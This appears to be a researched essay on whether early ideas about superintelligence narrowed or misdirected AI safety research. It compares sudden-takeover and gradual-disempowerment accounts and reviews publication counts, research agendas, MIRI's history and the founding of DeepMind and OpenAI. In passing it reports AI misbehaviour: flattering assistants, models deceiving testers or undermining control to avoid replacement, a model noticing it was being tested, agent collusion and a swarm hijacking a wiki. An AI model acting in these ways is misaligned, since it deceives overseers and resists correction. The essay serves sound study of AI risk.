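The essay contains a good reply. It describes a world with about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, where many customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. Those who insist on the truth use AI less, start fewer companies and gradually lose ground. Truthful warnings are available there, but few people want them. A warning may also fail to end a race, since a leader who believes it still loses by stopping alone. Wiblin put the ownership objection to David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*.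 In Wiblin's summary, Duvenaud thinks competition creates a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI is perfectly aligned.

Whether corrigibility would prevent gradual disempowerment depends on who can correct the systems. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* suggests that it would, since people could correct the systems whenever they disliked the results. But if a company owns a corrigible system, the company is the one that can correct it, and it may be satisfied with results that the public dislikes.

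The account is more open to challenge on how long imperfect alignment would last. The essay points out that people would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment during the slow decline. Systems aligned well enough to help would make their successors better aligned, while systems misaligned enough to sabotage the work would bring back the familiar danger of a takeover. Shulman had made much the same argument in 2019. The essay's guess is therefore that a future in which alignment is solved and everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people. If power did become that concentrated, the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe would still have worked as they feared for everyone outside the small group.

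People also disagree about whether a loss of relative influence would be bad. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* thinks it acceptable for people to receive less than 1 percent of world income if they live well and AI systems treat them well. If the population stays the same and human income triples while the economy grows 300-fold, the average person becomes three times richer even though the human share of income falls from 100 percent to 1 percent. But people would then have to bid for land and energy against buyers with 99 times their income, and they would have little power to protect what they had.

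Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out conflict. In these accounts, feedback loops only make matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise against AI, perhaps long before it is powerful enough to threaten them, and thinks the expectation of superintelligence could itself cause a sudden break in society. This makes a smooth decline less plausible, but people might still lose control if a government used an automated police force to suppress the opposition.

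### What each account asks of researchers

Someone who expects a sudden takeover and someone who expects a gradual loss of control would look for different warning signs and recommend different work.

| | Sudden takeover | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | A model deceives its testers or tries to copy itself | People review a shrinking share of decisions and spending |
| Technical work | Tests that models cannot recognise, monitoring, protection against theft | Truthful assistants, the study of many interacting systems |
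| Institutions | International control of advanced AI, emergency response | Oversight in each sector, taxes on AI revenue, stronger democratic procedures |
| How the remedy can fail | One dangerous system escapes notice | Countries that adopt it fall behind those that do not |

For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control like the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of regulators who share data, as financial regulators do to spot threats to the whole banking system. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. They also propose measuring how complicated laws have become, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise places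 much of the work outside AI companies, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs.

Some safety research would help in both cases. A reliable way of telling whether a model is honest would expose a treacherous system, and it would also let people trust a model's warning that they were losing influence.

Other measures can reduce one risk while increasing the other. Putting all advanced AI under government control makes it easier to guard against a takeover, but it strengthens the state just when Kulveit and colleagues fear it will stop needing its citizens. They suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests, which might preserve individual influence. But if the delegates all ran on a model with a hidden goal, the model could pursue that goal in every negotiation.

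*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recommends leaving most of the work on gradual loss until later, when people will understand the problem better and have more capable AI to help them. Christiano's estimate of the danger in the coming year is another reason to address sudden takeover first. Measurement is an exception, because researchers will need figures from before AI systems took over much of the work. To measure in 2030 how many decisions people have given up, for example, they will need a record from 2026 of how many decisions people still made.

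## Whether the assumptions narrowed or misdirected research

The complaint that early claims misdirected AI safety research can mean four things. Researchers may have wasted effort on problems that did not matter, neglected problems that did, or started useful work later than they could have. The claims may also have done harm outside research, by inspiring people to found the companies now racing to build superintelligence. Each charge needs different evidence, so a critic can be right about one and wrong about the others.

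| Charge | What would prove it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted effort | Nobody used the results, and the same people had a better option given what they knew | A project that failed |
| Neglect | An important problem got little work because of an inherited belief | An important problem that got little work |
| Delay | Researchers could have done the work earlier and put it off because of an inherited belief | Work that had to wait for systems to study |
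| Harm | Founders took their reasons from the claims, would not otherwise have started, and made matters worse | A founder who had read Bostrom |

### What researchers publish

If the old assumptions dominated the field, most of its papers should be about superintelligent agents. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) checked this in *AI Safety for Everyone* by searching two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined a term such as "machine learning" with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added others by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates and sorted those into eight types of risk.

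The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as blurred photographs that cause an image classifier to fail. The smallest, which they called undesirable behaviour, included corrigibility, machines that rewrite their own code, and the containment of a malevolent superintelligence. They conclude that AI safety mostly continues the older kind of safety engineering that makes aircraft and medicines safe.

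Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review shows that a large body of safety research has little to do with superintelligence, but not what share of the whole it makes up, because their method favours finding such research. Searching for "robust" turns up many papers on noisy data, although they kept only those that gave safety as a motive. Their search, which closed on 1 November 2023, also used databases that leave out most preprints, company reports and web forums, where people inspired by Good and Bostrom tend to publish and where, as Ahmed's team found, newcomers learn their ideas.

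*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* compares safety research with AI ethics, the study of fairness, accountability and the harm that AI systems already do. It used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 of the 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only safety keywords appeared in 2,874 of the selected papers, only ethics keywords in 2,959, and both in 609. Most collaborations between co-authors (83.1 percent) stayed within one field. About 5 percent of the papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two fields.

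This sample also excludes preprints, and the author network leaves out the 78 percent of authors with only one paper. Of the remaining authors, 51 percent had used keywords from both fields, so the camps are less sharply divided than they appear from the collaboration figure.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examined 3,555 safety and ethics papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both. By these scores, 95.4 percent of the papers showed no substantial engagement. Only six of the remaining 163 dealt with the collective safety of many AI systems, meaning collusion, failures that affect many systems at once, and failures to coordinate.

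That last figure counts the six papers that discuss the subject and also engage with the other field, not all of the papers among the 3,555 that discuss it. Collusion between agents is one of the concerns that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found mostly on the safety side. Their ethics sample comes from just two conferences, and they left out the forums. At first, their scores agreed only moderately with the model's (0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons, which makes the second pair of figures less independent.

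A different kind of count covers tests instead of papers. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 published benchmarks that check whether AI agents behave safely when they can use tools and take actions. They classified each by where the danger comes from:

| Source of the danger | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The surroundings, such as a web page with hidden instructions | 13 |
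| Interaction between several agents | 9 |
| Incentives in the task, such as a sales target that rewards cheating | 8 |
| The agent's own tendencies, such as scheming or resisting shutdown | 6 |
| A user who asks for something harmful | 4 |

A field that based its idea of danger on a single machine pursuing its own goal would presumably have put scheming near the top and interacting agents near the bottom. The count leaves out tests of models that cannot act, purely theoretical work, and anything companies have not published. It is also a weak guide to quality. Li and colleagues warn that coverage is often shallower than it looks, and when they ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks, they found no evidence that the four ranked the models alike.

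In these samples of published research, early assumptions about superintelligence have not displaced all other work. But the samples don't measure funding or working hours, and a single well-funded team could matter more than a hundred papers.

### What current agendas assume

Research agendas are better evidence of what people believe, because their authors have to justify the choice of problems. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the approach of Google DeepMind, the AI company whose co-founder Shane Legg is among the thirty authors. They list five assumptions of their own:

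- Developers will keep using present methods, which rely on large amounts of computing and data.
- AI will not stop improving when it matches the most capable people.
- The timing is uncertain, though powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030.
- AI systems that do research could set off a runaway feedback loop.
- Abilities will not jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow steadily.

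Shah and colleagues argue for each of these assumptions and explain how it affects their plans, so these are no longer framing assumptions in the strict sense. They also describe what would prove the assumptions wrong. For example, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if an entirely new method replaced machine learning.

Participants from 11 countries contributed to *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 agenda, so agreement across the wider field is easier to judge from it. The table compares both documents with the five inherited assumptions.

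| Inherited assumption | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Singapore, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence as one scale | Partly: ability compared with skilled adults on a wide range of tasks | Yes, in the definition of superintelligence |
| Fixed goal | No: misalignment means knowingly acting against the developer's intent | No: work concentrates on behaviour |
| Explosive self-improvement | Plausible, and a reason to automate safety research | AI's ability to do AI research is one of several things to assess |
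| One dominant machine | No, but harm from many interacting systems is out of scope | No: monitoring covers the wider ecosystem of AI systems |
| Sudden takeover | No large jumps expected; gradual disempowerment out of scope | Covers both active seizure and passive surrender of control |

The old vocabulary has lasted better than the old assumptions. *The Singapore Consensus* takes its definitions of intelligence, AGI and superintelligence largely from Mark Gubrud, Legg and Bostrom. Yet it explains that scientists do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so in practice alignment means making AI behave as intended. More than a hundred people helped to write the document, so it naturally includes many views, and its breadth is weaker evidence than the choices of a single company.

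Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind leave out structural risks, which arise between people, organisations and AI systems when no single one of them is at fault. They explain that such risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot supply, and that each needs its own remedy. These reasons don't depend on Bostrom's singleton or the early focus on a single superintelligent machine, so they might have excluded structural risks even without that influence.

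Shah and colleagues also postpone the problem of superintelligence. Their plan covers systems that match the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it relies on aligned systems at that level to help align their successors. Good had a similar hope in 1965, which MIRI rejected in 2014, but Shah and colleagues want the first system aligned before anyone takes its advice.

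The agenda also postpones work on goal drift, in which a system's aims change as it learns new concepts while working. Shah and colleagues thought this was unlikely to arise soon because models were poor at learning new concepts in this way. Part of their evidence came from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Models' scores on these puzzles have risen sharply since the paper appeared. This weakens one reason for waiting, though it does not mean that a model's goals will drift. Shah and colleagues had advised monitoring this learning ability to see when the risk became more plausible.

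### The record of agent foundations

The charge of wasted effort is strongest against agent foundations, the mathematical programme that MIRI set out in 2014, because it relied more than any other work on the early claims about superintelligence. But in 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI partly answered the programme's question about logical uncertainty. They published an algorithm called a logical inductor, which assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, though it is far too slow to be practical.

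MIRI's priorities changed in stages. From 2017 it put more effort into engineering-heavy research. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The agent foundations team left in June 2024 to work independently. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, wrote that the new objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) considered extinction extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research.

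Bourgon had two reasons for this retreat. He thought the whole field of alignment was very unlikely to make progress fast enough, and he saw that the release of ChatGPT had made governments more willing to listen. Neither reason implies that the mathematics was useless or that the research asked the wrong questions.

In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee thought a later research push, in 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Because the employee was judging colleagues' work, the admission of failure carries more weight than the praise. Agent foundations also has some support outside MIRI. Shah and colleagues name it among the long-term bets worth funding, although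 they leave it out of their main approach because they want methods that developers can apply to current systems at short notice. *The Singapore Consensus* also calls for stronger theoretical foundations for advanced agents.

Critics in the same discussion quoted a review by the journalist Clara Collier, who pointed out that Yudkowsky's early arguments were about hand-coded programs. She complained that the central story had not changed even though modern systems learn from human writing. The employee answered that the type of machine had never been crucial, because any system powerful enough to transform the world would be very hard to make safe.

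The argument that the danger is the same for every design may support the early warnings about superintelligence, but it is a weaker defense of the research, because different designs may need different remedies. The Löbian obstacle is a problem for a machine that trusts its successors on the basis of proof, which language models do not do. MIRI published its agenda two years after a deep neural network had won the best-known image-recognition contest, so it had some warning that future systems might be built differently.

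The criticism is therefore partly right. Developers have made little direct use of the results, and MIRI relied too heavily on one guess about how machines would reason. But few people were working on the control of advanced AI in 2014, nobody knew which approach would succeed, and the work occupied only a small group for some years. The criticism would be stronger if this work had left a more promising line of research without staff.

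### Many systems and present harms

The early assumptions may have drawn attention away from research on groups of AI systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes insurance for AI agents, estimates that at most fifty people worldwide work full time on the failures that emerge when agents interact. *Worse Together* (2026) maintains that groups of agents have already done serious harm, and cites a swarm that hijacked a public wiki. In its own experiments, when each member of a human team had a separate agent, the agents could get in one another's way and leave the whole team worse off.

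These complaints seem to conflict with the findings of Li and colleagues, who counted nine multi-agent benchmarks and rated the coverage as high. The narrowness of the tests may explain the conflict. According to *GT-HarmBench* (2026), earlier benchmarks tend to examine one game or a limited class of games, and they concentrate on conflict and miss miscoordination between agents that share a goal.

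The figure of fifty is a guess from a proposal that depends on readers taking these failures seriously, but the shortage is probably real. It is less certain that old ideas caused it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attributes the shortage to economics, since everyone would benefit from better models of such failures but no single company would gain enough to pay for them. Single systems are also the easier problem, so MIRI is probably the only place where the belief in one dominant machine added much to the neglect. Newer ideas such as patchwork AGI have since given researchers a reason to study these failures further.

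According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction also draws talent, money and attention away from work on the harm AI is already doing to people, many of them in marginalised communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes this argument as one source of the division between the fields but does not test it.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this question in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate social problems, or as beneficial. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

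This is good evidence against the idea that public concern is a fixed quantity, so that more fear of extinction must mean less fear of biased software. However, an experiment with headlines cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. The result also applies less well to institutions, because a foundation cannot give the same money to two projects and a minister's time is limited. To prove that institutions were distracted, a critic would need grant records or parliamentary timetables that show money or time moving from one subject to the other.

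Ethics papers slightly outnumber safety papers in the conference counts, so safety has not reduced ethics to a fringe subject, though there might have been even more ethics papers without it. The low rate of collaboration between the two fields also makes it unlikely that safety grew by recruiting established ethics researchers, but it could have attracted students who would otherwise have chosen ethics.

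Some present harms called more for the use of existing methods than for more research. Casper and Mindermann report that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They describe the science on sexual images of children and other image-based abuse as comparatively mature, with standards and adoption as the bottleneck. They cite a finding that 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their pictures into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. Companies' failure to use known safeguards is a serious problem, but it is not the fault of researchers who preferred to think about superintelligence.

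### Work that came late

It is hard to tell whether early assumptions delayed research on multi-agent systems or whether there was too little to study. Critch and Krueger called for technical work on many interacting systems in 2020, yet most multi-agent tests are much more recent. The general history of agent benchmarks explains a good part of the gap. Li and colleagues found only two safety benchmarks for language-model agents from 2023, and the sharpest growth came in 2025. Casper and Mindermann note that companies also began to release agents in large numbers that year. Researchers designing a test in 2020 would have had few suitable agents to examine.

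Training machines on human preferences is a better candidate for research that the early assumptions steered people away from. Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning had existed since 2000, but the founders of AI safety did little practical work of this kind for many years. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people pick the better of two short clips about 900 times. Their method led to the training used for chatbots today.

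A researcher who believed that only a complete theory could make superintelligence safe had little reason to try such an experiment. But the experiment also needed deep reinforcement learning, which became practical only around 2013 to 2015, so the inherited belief can explain a delay of perhaps two or three years. Christiano came to the problem from the superintelligence debate, which therefore also helped to produce the work it may have delayed.

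Research on resilience, which prepares society to withstand failures and misuse, may have suffered more. In *The Singapore Consensus* it was the last part of the chapter on control. Casper and Mindermann made it one of four main areas in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. People who expect a single decisive takeover will see little point in preparing to recover from failure, since they expect nobody to be able to recover. It is therefore plausible that resilience was neglected because researchers inherited this expectation from early claims about superintelligence. No one has shown that this was the actual reason, and engineers in many industries have also worked on prevention before emergency planning.

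### The founding of the companies

The strongest evidence of influence concerns the founding of DeepMind, which is also the most awkward case for a field concerned with AI's risks, because DeepMind builds AI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010. Legg had written a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*, and told an interviewer on LessWrong in 2011 that AI was the "number 1 risk for this century". In 2010 Legg and Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers.

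OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That May, in an email later made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In another of the emails, from September 2017, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that one of OpenAI's aims was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and noted Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one.

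These statements pass the premise test. Racing a rival to build a dangerous machine makes sense mainly if whoever builds it first will have great power over everyone else, which is the decisive-lead claim. Cade described the same reasoning among governments in 1966. Bostrom wrote to warn people, but the founders acted more like followers of Good, who wanted the machine built early. Yudkowsky's institute wanted that too at first.

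In February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent, and knew about DeepMind's funding only secondhand. But he knew firsthand why OpenAI was started, and the 2015 emails support his account of that decision.

It is less clear whether the companies would have existed without these claims. Google had its own deep learning team by 2011, and the commercial success of neural networks would have attracted investors, so large AI companies would have appeared without Good, Bostrom or Yudkowsky. It is much less likely that two of them would have announced AGI as their goal by 2015, when most academic researchers still considered the subject disreputable. The claims probably brought the race forward by some years and influenced who took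 part.

The last part of the charge, that this made matters worse, remains unresolved. An earlier race leaves less time to solve the technical problems, but companies whose founders feared superintelligence have paid for a large share of the research on controlling it, and competitors without that fear might have paid for less. The founders' stated motives don't resolve the question, because people can start a race even when their aim is to keep someone worse from winning it. Altman's argument also gave each later group that doubted the existing companies a reason to start its own.

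### What there would have been without the claims

The first defence of the early claims is that, without them, there might have been no field to misdirect. This is false if AI safety is defined broadly, because engineers would have studied unreliable classifiers and unsafe robots even if Good had never written about ultraintelligent machines, as the review of 383 papers suggests. If the definition covers only catastrophic harm, the defence is close to true for the years before 2014. Nearly everyone then working on how to control a machine more capable than people had come to the subject through Good, Vinge or their readers. Richard Posner reached a similar worry in 2004 largely without Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but he founded no research programme.

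Research also changed when the technology did. The number of safety papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found has grown since 2016, and they note that ideas such as corrigibility now appear in work on both present and distant risks. OpenAI stopped viewing AGI as one discontinuous moment. Collier complains that the story stayed the same, which is fair to parts of Yudkowsky's writing but much less fair to a field that now trains models on human feedback, examines their internal workings and tests them for deception. If the assumptions once confined researchers, they stopped doing so soon after there were capable systems to experiment on.

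Some of the early claims also look stronger than they did in 2019. People who feared that machines would deceive their overseers then relied mostly on thought experiments. *The Singapore Consensus* could later cite models that used limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios, for instance to avoid replacement. A year after that, Casper and Mindermann described such behaviour as a major practical challenge for safety testing. In their example, Claude 4.6 remarked so often that it was probably being tested that evaluators at Apollo Research concluded their results could not provide reliable evidence of its alignment. METR has also measured how much machines speed up the design of better machines, a possibility Good had only speculated about.

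Postponing work on superintelligence can be criticised as neglect. Shah and colleagues postponed it in 2025 because they expected to see dangerous abilities coming in time to study them. They recognised that AI systems doing AI research could shorten that time, and proposed automating safety research to keep pace. They wrote that safety would need greater investment if automation helped capabilities more than safety, but left how to do this to future work.
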